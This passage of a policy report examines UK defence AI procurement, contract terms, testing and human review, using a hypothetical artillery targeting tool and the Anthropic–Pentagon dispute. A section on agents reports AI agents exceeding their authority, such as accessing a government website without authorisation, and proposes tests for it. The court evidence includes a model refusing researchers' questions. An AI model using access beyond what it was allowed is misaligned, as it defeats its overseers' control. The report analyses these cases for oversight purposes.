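Meanwhile the brigade still has a tool that misses netted howitzers. The brigade could keep using the old version with a warning, install the new one and have someone recheck every netted vehicle, or stop using the tool. British soldiers could die if the tool misses a howitzer, as could a lorry driver if it mislabels the lorry. The commander can only weigh these risks if the supplier has told the Army about both faults. Two brigades might also use different versions for several weeks and get different rankings of the same vehicles, so the logs need to record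 which version each brigade used.

CSIS suggests settling some of this in advance by agreeing what would trigger a decision about retraining: signs that performance is drifting, incident reports from users, a significant change in the operating environment, or a change in defence policy. The netting would count as a change in the environment. A change in policy might be a new rule that officers must have at least two minutes to veto a strike. The contract should also specify who pays for the changes such a rule would require.

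Under the proposal, the RAISO would make routine retraining decisions and send material changes up the approval chain. The RAISO currently oversees processes, so this would add decisions about individual systems to the job. An Army with one RAISO and dozens of AI tools could easily build up a queue of these decisions.

### What the terms would cost a small firm

CSIS wants contracts to include notice and retraining triggers, among other terms. It warns that existing rules on companies' own intellectual property can disadvantage small firms. It does not estimate what its proposals would cost those firms, so the costs below are inferences.

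| Term | What the MOD gets | Likely cost to a small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Escrow | A neutral third party keeps the data, weights and configuration, and releases them if the supplier fails or refuses access | Fees, a new deposit after each retraining, and some risk to its most valuable secrets |
| Exit and migration tools | Help to move the system to another supplier | Engineers' time spent making it easier for a rival to replace the firm |
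| Step-in rights | Power to take over the work if the supplier cannot do it | Detailed handover plans, and perhaps nervous investors |
| Named successor | A replacement company identified in advance | Sharing information with a possible competitor |
| Notice periods | Time to prepare before a service changes or ends | Keeping an unprofitable service going, which may be impossible for a firm that has run out of money |
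| Upstream disclosure | A list of the models and components inside the product, and the countries where it runs | Tracking every component, including those whose makers will not give details |
| Retraining triggers | Decisions about retraining at agreed moments | Keeping specialists available for work the firm cannot schedule |

A more basic limit of escrow is that a supplier can deposit only what it holds. A small British company might build the artillery tool on a large American model that it rents over the internet. It could put its own code, data and settings in escrow, but not the American model's weights. If the American company withdrew the service, the MOD would recover the rest of the tool but not the part that recognises howitzers. Disclosure is cheaper than escrow and should probably come first, since it would show the MOD whether escrow can work at all.

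CSIS also wants the MOD to pay for monitoring, evaluation, retraining and updates as a normal part of the contract, with a protected budget. For a small firm, this would turn some of the costs in the table into steady income. Without that funding, a large company could absorb the costs, but a small one might have to raise its price or not bid. Terms meant to stop the MOD depending on one supplier could then reduce the number of suppliers it can choose from.

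The continuity and disclosure terms would apply only to contracts above a threshold, which CSIS does not define. A threshold based on price would spare many small firms but miss a cheap tool that chooses targets. A better threshold would depend on how much authority the software has and how hard it would be to replace. A start-up selling a tool that can fire unless an officer objects would still have to accept all the terms, but one selling software for sorting personnel records could avoid most of them.

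### When a supplier's terms limit a commander

The commander in the earlier artillery example chose the limits within which the software could fire. A supplier can add its own limits by writing them into its terms of use or by training a model to refuse certain requests. Company employees who have never seen the battlefield then help decide what a force may do.

*AI in defence*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, gives a hypothetical British example in which a defence organisation urgently buys a tool called Raven Assist to sort sensor data so that analysts can spot threats sooner. The supplier's terms forbid using the tool to select or guide lethal force, and the supplier may suspend the service if a customer breaks them. At first the organisation uses the tool for analysis and training, away from live operations.

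Users then begin to rely on Raven Assist closer to live missions, and a contractor feeds its output into another system used for operational decisions. The supplier later learns that this output was one of several inputs to a decision about tasking a drone. The customer replies that a person remained responsible and that the tool made no decisions. The supplier says its restriction was meant to keep the tool well away from that kind of decision.

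Both positions are reasonable. Raven Assist still only analyses data, the lowest degree of delegation, but its outputs are now used much closer to an attack, and a ban on "lethal targeting" doesn't define how close is allowed. The customer has a good case if the drone only went to take a second look, but the supplier's worry is easier to understand if the drone was armed and the analysts had no time to check the tool's output.

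Hogan Lovells recommends that suppliers who consider a restriction important back it with technical controls, such as access permissions, logs and hard limits on how the tool can be used. For example, Raven Assist could be built so that it cannot send data to any system that controls weapons. That would prevent an argument about wording, but it would also let the supplier restrict what the force could do, unless the MOD controlled the permissions. The two sides could agree a way to approve new uses, and limit the supplier's right to suspend so that it could block an unapproved use without shutting down the tool during an operation.

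Fast buying makes this harder, because it may be unclear at the start which other systems will use the tool's outputs. Procurement law also often limits how far the parties can change a contract after signing it. If the MOD thinks an analysis tool may later support attacks, it should say so in the original competition, so that suppliers who object can drop out and the project team can assess the risk.

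### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A similar argument broke out in the United States in early 2026. Since 2024, the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had been using Claude, a family of AI models made by the American company Anthropic. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive described uses that included intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation.

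Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a chronology from the court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still barred the government from using Claude for autonomous killing in war or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and Anthropic refused on 26 February.

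Amodei said that officials had threatened to cancel Anthropic's contracts and label the company a supply chain risk, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic vs Pentagon*. They had also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over private industry, to remove the restrictions. Hegseth formally determined on 3 March that the company was a supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

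Todd Blanche, the head of the Justice Department, made the US government's case in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. He wrote that the military needed full access to any model built into its sensitive systems, and that operational control belonged to the president and the defence department, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026) made a related argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thought that a supplier of essential AI makes operations uncertain if it keeps control over lawful uses.

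Anthropic said it feared the military might use its products for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that the designation was not legally sound and said it applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department, not to everything the department's contractors did.

Two courts have since reached different results, because the department relied on two separate laws. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found that the designation under one law was invalid and was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She described the government's evidence as "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Her ruling left the Pentagon free to reject Anthropic's terms and buy from someone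 else (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why". The dissenting judge thought this law, like the one in the California case, required malicious intent.

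The court had evidence of both kinds of supplier limit. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would breach its terms. The department feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

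That evidence has limits. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Keeping a copy on the customer's own computers therefore did not remove the concern, because the supplier had still shaped the model's behaviour and would shape the next version.

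On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, but based on three major cases since 2018, Morse expected it to grant the rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

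Also on 20 November, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on television that the department was not using Claude for "war activities". In remarks quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two prohibitions in the court's chronology, since a ban on managing a battle would affect far more systems than a ban on autonomous killing. He may have had other terms in mind, or been describing how the two prohibitions worked in practice.

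The same sort of contract term could cause disputes in Britain, even though the MOD says it does not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons. British policy allows human control through limits set in advance, so the MOD might regard an artillery tool that fires by itself within a preset area as properly controlled. A supplier might call the same tool an autonomous weapon and object. The government has refused to define autonomous weapons, so the two sides would have no official British definition to refer to.

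A supplier's limit can also be useful. It may prevent a dangerous use that a commander under pressure would have allowed, or reflect the company's knowledge of where its model fails. But the company can easily change its terms, and it does not answer to Parliament. If a limit is right, the MOD could adopt it as its own rule and write it into the contract, so it still applies when the supplier changes.

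### American models and a British switch

Either the US government or the company that supplies an American model could end Britain's access to it. An analysis in War on the Rocks (2026) describes anxiety in Westminster about a "kill switch" that would let someone in the United States cut off AI that British forces were using. It also notes that British evaluators depend on trust and goodwill to get access to the most advanced models for testing.

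The danger depends on how the MOD runs the model. If British forces send requests to servers in America, a withdrawal could immediately stop any work that relies on the model. A copy on secure British computers might keep running for months, but it would gradually become less useful without updates, and the licence might not allow the MOD to keep it. JSP 936 therefore recommends that teams check foreign export controls on data as well as on algorithms and models, so that the MOD stays free to operate and modify its AI.

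Britain would also lose out by refusing American AI. War on the Rocks lists priority access to the world's most powerful models among the benefits of partnership, and Britain doesn't have enough computing power of its own to replace them. Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, announced a new partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy in September 2026. If the best available model misses fewer ambulances under tarpaulins than a British one, choosing the British model for independence could lead to more deaths.

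Palantir, an American company, sells the MOD data-analysis platforms that bring together data from many sources and organise the work people do with it. A force could fairly quickly replace a model that summarises reports if another did the job as well, but replacing a platform could mean moving the data, rebuilding connections to other systems, setting up permissions again and retraining staff. The MOD might find leaving too disruptive even if it had every legal right to do so, which makes export tools and common data formats at least as important as rights to model weights.

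In March 2026 the government told departments to prioritise British AI suppliers, according to CSIS. Arondite's £3.1 million Sovereign Harness contract, part of the Sovereign AI programme, is meant to let the armed forces swap models from many suppliers inside the company's Cobalt software. Ministers say this should reduce reliance on a few providers, according to LBC's *British AI firms handed first contracts in £180m government scheme*.

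Sovereign Harness could make a supplier's threat to withdraw much less serious. If one company banned a use that the MOD considered essential, the MOD could try another company's model without replacing Cobalt. But the new model would come with its own terms and refusals. It would also need testing before anyone relied on it. The Defence AI Centre's vendor-neutral testing platform, described in its *Launching the AI Model Arena*, might help with that.

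The American experience suggests that switching models may take time. The Pentagon allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude, and it kept using the model to support operations in Iran after talks with Anthropic had collapsed, according to CNBC reporting cited by Freedom Bunker. The MOD should be able to switch faster if it prepares. It would need its own evaluation data, a second model that it had already tested for the same job, and a record of the settings that made the first model work.

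Under the government's other contract in the same round, Doubleword will give government access to open-weight models on computers in Britain over 18 months. The makers of these models publish the weights, so a user with suitable hardware can run a copy without sending requests to the developer. Running models this way offers more protection from a sudden withdrawal than switching between several American services, all of which Washington might restrict at once. The Cabinet Office said the work would have civilian benefits as well as being useful to the state, but did not promise that these models would run on the MOD's most secret systems.

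Sovereign Harness also leaves the MOD more dependent on Arondite. The MOD could replace every model in Cobalt and still need Arondite, a company of 80 people, to keep the platform working. Arondite keeps the intellectual property it creates under the programme, so the MOD would need escrow and step-in rights for the platform as well as for the models. The government has not published the contract, and its announcement does not mention escrow or step-in rights.

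## How a system that acts is tested and assured

The Ministry of Defence (MOD) could hold every right over the artillery tool and still not know how often it mistakes an ambulance for a howitzer. Assurance is meant to provide that kind of information. The MOD describes assurance as gathering evidence and arranging it into a logical argument, so that decision makers know how much confidence to place in a system. If assurance is poor, the forces might use a system before it is safe, or wait too long to use a good one.

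The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 requires confidence in a system to match how much people rely on it, and leaves the risk owner to judge whether the evidence is good enough. The version of the artillery tool that fires unless an officer objects therefore needs much stronger evidence than the version that only draws boxes round vehicles, even if both use the same model.

### Where the tool is supposed to work

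Testing starts from the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to work, because these determine which footage counts as evidence. For the artillery tool, the domain might be farmland in northern Europe, from April to October, in daylight, filmed by one type of camera on a drone flying at 100 to 300 metres. Snow, cities and thermal cameras would fall outside it. A narrow domain is cheaper to test, but the Army can't count on fighting only within it.

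When the MOD buys a civilian robot or autonomous vehicle containing AI, it must identify the "military delta", meaning the difference between the conditions the maker designed for and those of military use, and test for any loss of performance. For example, the maker of a drone that inspects power lines had no need to design it to find objects that people are trying to hide.

The team must also carry out a hazard analysis to find the dangers that AI adds, including failures in the data. For example, the team might find that the training footage contains thousands of howitzers but only eleven ambulances. It must then tell the people responsible for the safety of the whole system, who may be able to reduce the danger without changing the model, such as by stopping the guns from firing near the road to the field hospital.

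### Tracing a requirement through learned software

Engineers normally trace each software requirement down through several levels and back up again. For example, the rule that the artillery tool must never fire within 500 metres of the village leads to a high-level requirement to reject any target inside that zone. That leads to a low-level requirement to calculate the distance between two map references, then to the code that does so and a test of that code. If a shell lands in the village, an engineer can go back through these steps to look for the fault.

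The rule that the tool must not label an ambulance as a howitzer starts the same way. But nobody writes a low-level requirement for what makes a vehicle an ambulance, because the model learns that from examples. The Ministry of Defence accepts that, with machine learning, traceability is often lost at this level in both directions, which makes it hard to ensure that the software meets its requirements.

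JSP 936 asks teams to examine the learning process instead. They must show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the high-level requirement. For the ambulance rule, a team might specify footage of 5,000 ambulances of every type in use in the region, including some that are muddy, under trees or partly covered, and then show that the training method uses this footage properly.

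This is weaker than the chain it replaces. A team can collect all 5,000 examples of ambulances, and the model can still fail when an ambulance is parked next to a gun. Most of the evidence that the model has learned the right thing therefore has to come from testing its behaviour.

A sensible team would therefore keep as much as possible out of the model. Ordinary code can enforce the 500-metre zone, the forty-round limit and the permitted hours, and engineers can trace that code line by line. If the model labels the village church as a howitzer, the code will still stop the guns from firing.

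### Footage the model has never seen

JSP 936 divides machine learning data into three sets. The model learns from training data. Its developers use test data to decide when it has learned enough, and a separate team uses verification data to check the finished model. Test data is not enough for that check because the developers may keep adjusting the model until it scores well on that data.

The directive requires separate sets, and recommends collecting the verification data separately where possible. If all the footage comes from one week on one training area, the model may learn to identify howitzers by a barn that stands next to them. It will then find the howitzers in the verification footage too, because that footage shows the same barn.

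The data should also be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Balanced data may not match real-world proportions. Ambulances might make up one vehicle in 500 near the front, but the model may need a much higher share in its training data to learn to recognise them.

The separate team then tests inside, on and beyond the boundary of the domain. For the artillery tool, this might mean the following.

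| Position | Test | Acceptable result |
|---|---|---|
| Inside | Howitzer in a field at noon, seen from 200 metres up | Correct label |
| On the boundary | The same howitzer in failing light, seen from 300 metres up | Correct label, or a warning that the tool is unsure |
| Beyond | Howitzer in snow, seen from 600 metres up | No firing, and an alert to the officer |

The Ministry of Defence requires tests at the boundary of the AI's domain, tests of realistic edge cases, and a demonstration that the AI behaves safely when it receives inputs from outside that domain. The demonstration is the hardest to complete because a team can't test everything that might appear in front of a camera, even if it tries snow, smoke and a cracked lens.

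### Three thousand trials without a failure

A few hundred tests are too few to show with 95 per cent confidence that the tool mislabels fewer than one ambulance in 1,000 as a howitzer. The Army would need at least 2,995 independent trials, even if the tool passed them all. If the true error rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the tool would have a 99.9 per cent chance of passing each trial. Its chance of passing *n* trials in a row would be 0.999 to the power *n*, which first drops below 5 per cent when *n* is 2,995.

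About 3,000 trials without a failure would let the Army claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that failures are rarer than 1 in 1,000. A tool that did not meet that standard would have had less than one chance in twenty of passing them all. The number of failure-free trials needed is roughly three divided by the failure rate. Claiming that failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials, while 300 trials support only a claim of 1 in 100.

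A good tool can fail this test by bad luck. If its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the Army's limit, it still has about a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. The Army could allow one failure, but it would have to decide that beforehand and run about 4,700 trials.

The trials must also be independent. Three thousand frames from a video of one ambulance are closer to one trial than to 3,000. The Army would need to test with different vehicles and in different places, on different days and in different weather. If it wanted the same confidence in each of five types of terrain, it would need about 15,000 trials.

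Even an error rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high. If a tool mislabelled ambulances and all other protected vehicles at that rate, and processed 500 of them a day, it would mislabel one every two days on average. JSP 936 doesn't set a number of trials or an acceptable failure rate.

It does suggest another standard. Where AI replaces human decisions, a team may be able to argue that the risk is no greater than before. That is reasonable, since there is little point in rejecting a tool that fails once in 1,000 cases if tired officers fail once in 100. But the Army would need to measure how often its officers fail, which also takes trials. Software errors can also spread further, because a model that can't recognise a certain type of lorry affects every brigade that uses it, while an officer with the same weakness affects one headquarters.

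The MOD's new buying route for AI takes three months, which is a short time to gather such evidence. If each trial on a firing range took ten minutes, 3,000 trials would take 500 hours, or more than twelve weeks of working days. That leaves no time to fix a fault and start again. Testing on recorded footage is much quicker, because a computer could label 3,000 clips in minutes, but someone has to film and label the clips first, and the supplier must not have trained on them. The MOD could buy quickly with good evidence if it already held suitable footage. Otherwise, much of the testing would have to come after the contract.

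Dstl's *Largest ever UK defence AI trial conducted across land, sea and air* describes five days at Portland Harbour, when ships, ground vehicles and aircraft recorded visual, infrared and radar data for target-recognition algorithms. The trial could have produced an enormous number of images, but they would all show one harbour in five days of weather. The Ukrainian database that the Ministry of Defence is opening to British companies has a similar limitation despite its 6 million detections, because a drone that films one tank for a minute could account for hundreds of them.

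### When the model, the enemy or the terrain changes

The result of 3,000 trials applies only to one version of a model in one set of conditions. If the supplier retrains the model, or the MOD swaps it for another through Sovereign Harness, the Army can reuse the footage but not the old scores. JSP 936 requires tests of old behaviour after an update, partly to catch "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses an old skill while learning a new one. The MOD must also show again that the system performs satisfactorily after substantive changes to the parts around the model, which might include a new processor.

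A new enemy tactic does more damage, because it makes the footage out of date as well as the scores. The arithmetic above holds only if the trials resemble a random sample of what the tool will meet in use, and an enemy doesn't behave randomly. If the enemy discovers that a strip of orange cloth makes the tool classify a howitzer as a lorry, they will put orange cloth on every howitzer, and a mistake that occurred once in 1,000 trials will happen almost every time. This can happen even when the season, light and height are all within the approved domain.

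Changes of terrain are easier to notice because a brigade moves under orders. Soldiers have already taken ASGARD from Estonia to Kenya, where the vegetation, light and civilian vehicles are different. The Ministry of Defence wants companies that use the Ukrainian data to meet British requirements as well as Ukrainian ones, so they too will need evidence from outside Ukraine.

CSIS warns that a system that did well in tests can fail six months into operational use. To catch this, JSP 936 requires the MOD to keep checking that the surroundings are still within the system's domain and that the AI still performs acceptably. Both checks must happen at an "appropriate" rate, which the directive lets the people running the system decide.

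Checking the surroundings is fairly easy, because a drone can record its height and the light. The tool's performance is harder to check in a war, because often nobody knows the right answer. If the tool fails to detect a howitzer, nothing appears on the officer's screen, and the log won't show a mistake. If it destroys a vehicle, the wreck may be behind enemy lines, where it is hard to inspect.

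One remedy is for an analyst to label a random sample of the raw footage each day without seeing the tool's answers, then compare the two sets of labels. Labelling 3,000 vehicles at 50 a day would take 60 days, by which time the enemy might have changed camouflage again. But if the tool began to mislabel a fifth of all vehicles, the first day's 50 would almost certainly include several errors, enough to reveal the problem.

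### Lighter tests for routine updates

If a supplier retrained the artillery tool every month, repeating the full test each time would require 36,000 new trials a year, and the Army would probably stop updating the tool. CSIS proposes a quicker route for routine updates to address this problem.

CSIS is right that delay can do harm, since an outdated model can also get people killed. The quicker route could comply with JSP 936 if it saved time through automated tests and less paperwork. The directive makes no exception for routine updates, so a route that skipped tests of old or new behaviour would breach it.

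CSIS says its proposal would not weaken assurance for substantive changes. But some updates, like the one for netted howitzers, only look routine. Officials who choose the quick route based on how the supplier altered the model may miss changes in its behaviour.

Small losses can also add up. If a tool recognised 1 per cent fewer ambulances after each monthly update, each new version would look almost the same as the one before, but after a year the tool would miss more than a tenth of the ambulances it originally recognised. The MOD should therefore compare each version with the one it first approved, as well as with the previous one.

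Test footage also becomes less reliable with reuse. Each time a supplier sees its scores and adjusts the model, the model fits that particular footage a little better, even if nobody trains on it directly. The MOD would need to keep some footage secret and regularly add more. It could also require a full test after a fixed number of quick ones, which would limit how long a fault could go unnoticed.

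### Model cards, system cards and the handbook

Each team has to record all this so that the next team can use it. A model card is a short document that records a model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations. A system card covers the whole system and its operating environment. Both appear in the AI Practitioner's Handbook (AIPH), the Defence AI Centre's guide for industry. Whittaker, who summarises the handbook, explains that model cards alone do not give a full view of the risks, so teams also need system cards and data cards.

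The artillery tool's model card, for example, might record that the model mislabels 3 per cent of lorries under nets. Its system card would record how many missions an officer sees at once, how long she has to veto them and what the guns do if her screen loses its link. The recommending and veto versions could share a model card but would have very different system cards.

The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* proposes a system card to help security bodies evaluate AI that companies have built. The card's template covers legal and ethical questions, the supply chain, performance and security.

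The model card template is also part of the DAIC Assurance Framework, the Defence AI Centre's set of materials for applying JSP 936. The framework adds a risk assessment process, based on the directive's five risk ratings, and guidance on the questions assurance should answer. According to CSIS, teams across UK defence now use the model card. Some MOD organisations adapt the framework to their own work. The MOD says this makes assurance more relevant and streamlined, but it could also make the Navy's evidence harder to compare with the Army's.

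The AIPH gives companies templates and checklists, and sets out who should produce which evidence and when to refer a problem upwards. It calls for business, technical and user groups all to be represented, so that a system is tested from an operational as well as a technical point of view. The part on law, ethics and governance was unfinished when Whittaker wrote.

Suppliers can therefore find out what kinds of evidence the MOD wants, but not how much. CSIS recommends that the Defence AI Centre publish the minimum assurance needed at each level of risk. Until it does, a company could fill in every box on a model card without knowing whether the MOD would accept 300 trials without a failure or require 30,000. Completed cards for British targeting systems do not appear to be public, so outsiders can't see what the MOD has accepted.

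In a procurement notice for the Defence AI Centre, the Ministry of Defence (MOD) asked for a data science team that could both build AI tools and develop the performance metrics and assurance processes for evaluating prototypes. The people who build a tool often know best how it might fail, but they also have an interest in its success. JSP 936 requires a separate team for verification data, and the MOD would have to enforce that separation within such a contract. CSIS proposes going further, with the MOD buying testing from accredited companies independent of the system's supplier.

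### The AI Model Arena

The MOD's main new testing tool is the AI Model Arena, which the Defence AI Centre developed with the British company Advai and a government investment fund for national security technology. The centre announced the Arena in November 2025 and aimed to have it live by March 2026. Suppliers submit their models, and the Arena compares up to 100 of them at once on performance, reliability, robustness and security. It grew out of earlier work in which the Royal Navy and Advai tested several suppliers' models side by side.

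The Arena is an early filter. Procurement teams investigate the models that do well, and more comprehensive tests follow before deployment. The Defence AI Centre claims that the approach will ultimately deliver "the same insight as more intensive review techniques" in much less time. That is plausible for ranking twenty models on the same images, but much less so for a complete artillery tool, because the officer, the radio link and the guns can all fail in ways that a test of the model won't reveal.

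In a competition for AI-enabled drone swarms, the Ministry of Defence's *UK4 Notice* (2026), published on 3 September, invited companies to supply software that recognises military objects from autonomous drones over land. Taskforce RAID sponsors the work.

| Stage | Planned dates | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 September to 11 October 2026 | The Arena tests models on a set dataset |
| 2 | 14 to 30 October 2026 | Companies work with military users on increasingly representative data |
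| 3 | Early 2027 | Selected companies develop their models further with the MOD |

Testing how models perform is a better way to choose a supplier than reading proposals. Stage 2 also brings in users before the MOD commits itself, but it lasts only about two weeks. The notice describes the aim as a baseline for experimentation, so a place in Stage 3 would not mean that a model was ready for combat. The MOD also intends to add "multiple layers of decision-making behaviour" later. Those layers would need separate tests, since a model that recognises tanks accurately might still be part of a swarm that chooses a bad route.

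The notice left the details of the dataset and the scoring to a session for suppliers, and the MOD does not appear to have published any scores from the Arena. Some secrecy makes sense, because a list of the objects a model fails to recognise would be very useful to an enemy. The MOD could still publish how many trials it runs and how many models it rejects without revealing much.

CSIS describes the Arena as "a working pilot" and wants it to have permanent funding, more use cases and secure facilities for classified work. It also points out that Arena results have no defined route into monitoring after a system enters service. With such a route, a brigade that suspected its tool was getting worse could compare the tool's current performance with its score at purchase.

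### Agents that exceed their instructions

Unlike a model that only labels vehicles, an agent built on a general-purpose model may be able to open files, run programs and send messages. Testers therefore need to check whether it did anything it had no authority to do, as well as whether its answers were correct. For example, an agent asked to summarise every report on a bridge might produce an accurate summary by logging into a database that its user isn't allowed to see.

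AI agents have also behaved in unintended ways outside tests. In a speech in October 2026, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that an OpenAI agent had accessed information on an Australian government website without authorisation, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed cases of such behaviour. The British government plans to develop procedures for these incidents, including ways to contain them and support the people affected.

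These cases show that agents from leading companies can exceed their authority in the real world. They do not show how often this happens, which would require knowing how many tasks agents completed within their limits. An agent in a British headquarters would also have different tools, permissions and instructions. The incidents have little bearing on the artillery tool's recognition model, which only produces labels, but they matter a great deal for the Army's plan to put agentic AI in its headquarters.

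The MOD could adapt its tests by adding a separate requirement that the system stay within its authority. The operational design domain for a planning agent would list the systems it may use, and testers could leave a password in a file to see whether the agent tried it. The arithmetic for the number of trials still applies, but each trial is now a whole task that might take an hour. It is much easier to check that the network gives the agent no connection to the guns than to check that the agent would not use one.

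The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, can do some of the testing. Narayan said it was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But its access depends on voluntary agreements with developers (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). According to reports in September, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. The institute said that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

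Narayan was confident that testing would continue, but said that anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Even with full access, the institute's results would cover only the general model. The MOD would still have to test the agent a supplier built from it, connected to the files, maps and message systems of a real headquarters.

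## Whether a human check catches machine errors

Any system will make some mistakes, however well the MOD tests it. British policy relies on human involvement to stop those mistakes from doing harm, which only works if people notice when the machine is wrong. War on the Rocks calls the effectiveness of a "human in the loop" in military use "under-reported". The best evidence comes from a few experiments and an accident that killed two British airmen.

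### How many errors get through

The number of errors that pass a check depends on how many recommendations the software makes, how often it is wrong, and what share of its errors the reviewers catch:

errors that pass = recommendations × error rate × (1 − share caught)

Suppose the artillery tool recommends 1,000 targets and 50 of them are wrong. Reviewers who catch 80 per cent of the errors would let 10 through, while reviewers who catch 30 per cent would let 35 through. In both cases the MOD could truthfully say that a person had approved every strike.

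A headquarters that wants careful checks also has to find enough officers to do them, or attack fewer targets. Officers reportedly described taking 20 seconds to review a target in Gaza. At that rate, one officer could do 1,000 checks in less than six hours, about half a shift. At five minutes each, the same checks would take 83 hours and occupy seven officers on twelve-hour shifts.

Better software reduces the error rate, but it can also make reviewers less careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review of automation bias by Lyell and Coiera. In the studies it covered, people made significantly more errors from over-reliance when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

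| Error rate | Share of errors caught | Errors that pass, per 1,000 recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 10 |
| 5% | 30% | 35 |
| 1% | 80% | 2 |
| 1% | 30% | 7 |

If a new model cut the error rate from 5 to 1 per cent, but officers relaxed and caught 30 per cent of errors instead of 80, the number missed per 1,000 recommendations would fall from 10 to 7. The Army would have only 30 per cent fewer wrong strikes, even though the model made 80 per cent fewer errors.

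The formula leaves out two other kinds of failure. Reviewers may reject good advice. If they turned down a tenth of the 950 correct recommendations, 95 enemy guns would stay in action. The tool may also fail to detect a howitzer, in which case it makes no recommendation for anyone to check. Researchers call this second failure an error of omission, and following bad advice an error of commission.

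### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including 1,000 in Britain. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten aircraft.

In most rounds, a supposed teammate then gave advice, and participants could keep their answer or change it. The researchers varied whether the teammate was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training. They also chose at random whether the advice was right.

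Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time when they had the chance. With advice from AI, the people who knew least about AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge made people overconfident. This suggests that a one-hour introduction to AI might do an army more harm than good, although the differences are fairly small.

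Changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, because the advice was often right. Many participants also struggled with the task. The average practice score was 2.65 out of five, when guessing would have scored 2.5. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has little basis for rejecting a machine's answer, however sceptical they are.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could find the right answer by looking carefully.

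| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds correct | 52% | 77% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| The same, as a share of rounds where the AI was wrong (adjusted for background) | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The cadets did much better, but they may have caught fewer than 92 per cent of the AI's errors. Judging by the number of rounds, their 8.3 per cent rate of automation bias appears to be a share of all easier rounds with wrong AI advice, including those where a cadet had already made the same mistake. In those rounds the cadet would keep the wrong answer, and the study would not count it as automation bias.

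If the cadets' first answers were wrong 23 per cent of the time, as in the practice rounds, then with those cases included they caught roughly 69 per cent of the AI's errors. The same calculation gives 34 per cent for the public. If an AI made 1,000 recommendations and 5 per cent were wrong, about 16 of the 50 errors would get past the cadets and 33 would get past the public. The real rounds had a time limit that the practice rounds lacked, so both groups may have done worse than this.

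The study also reports that each group rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of the easier rounds. This figure seems to include everyone who kept their original answer, even those who were already right, so it probably overstates distrust of AI.

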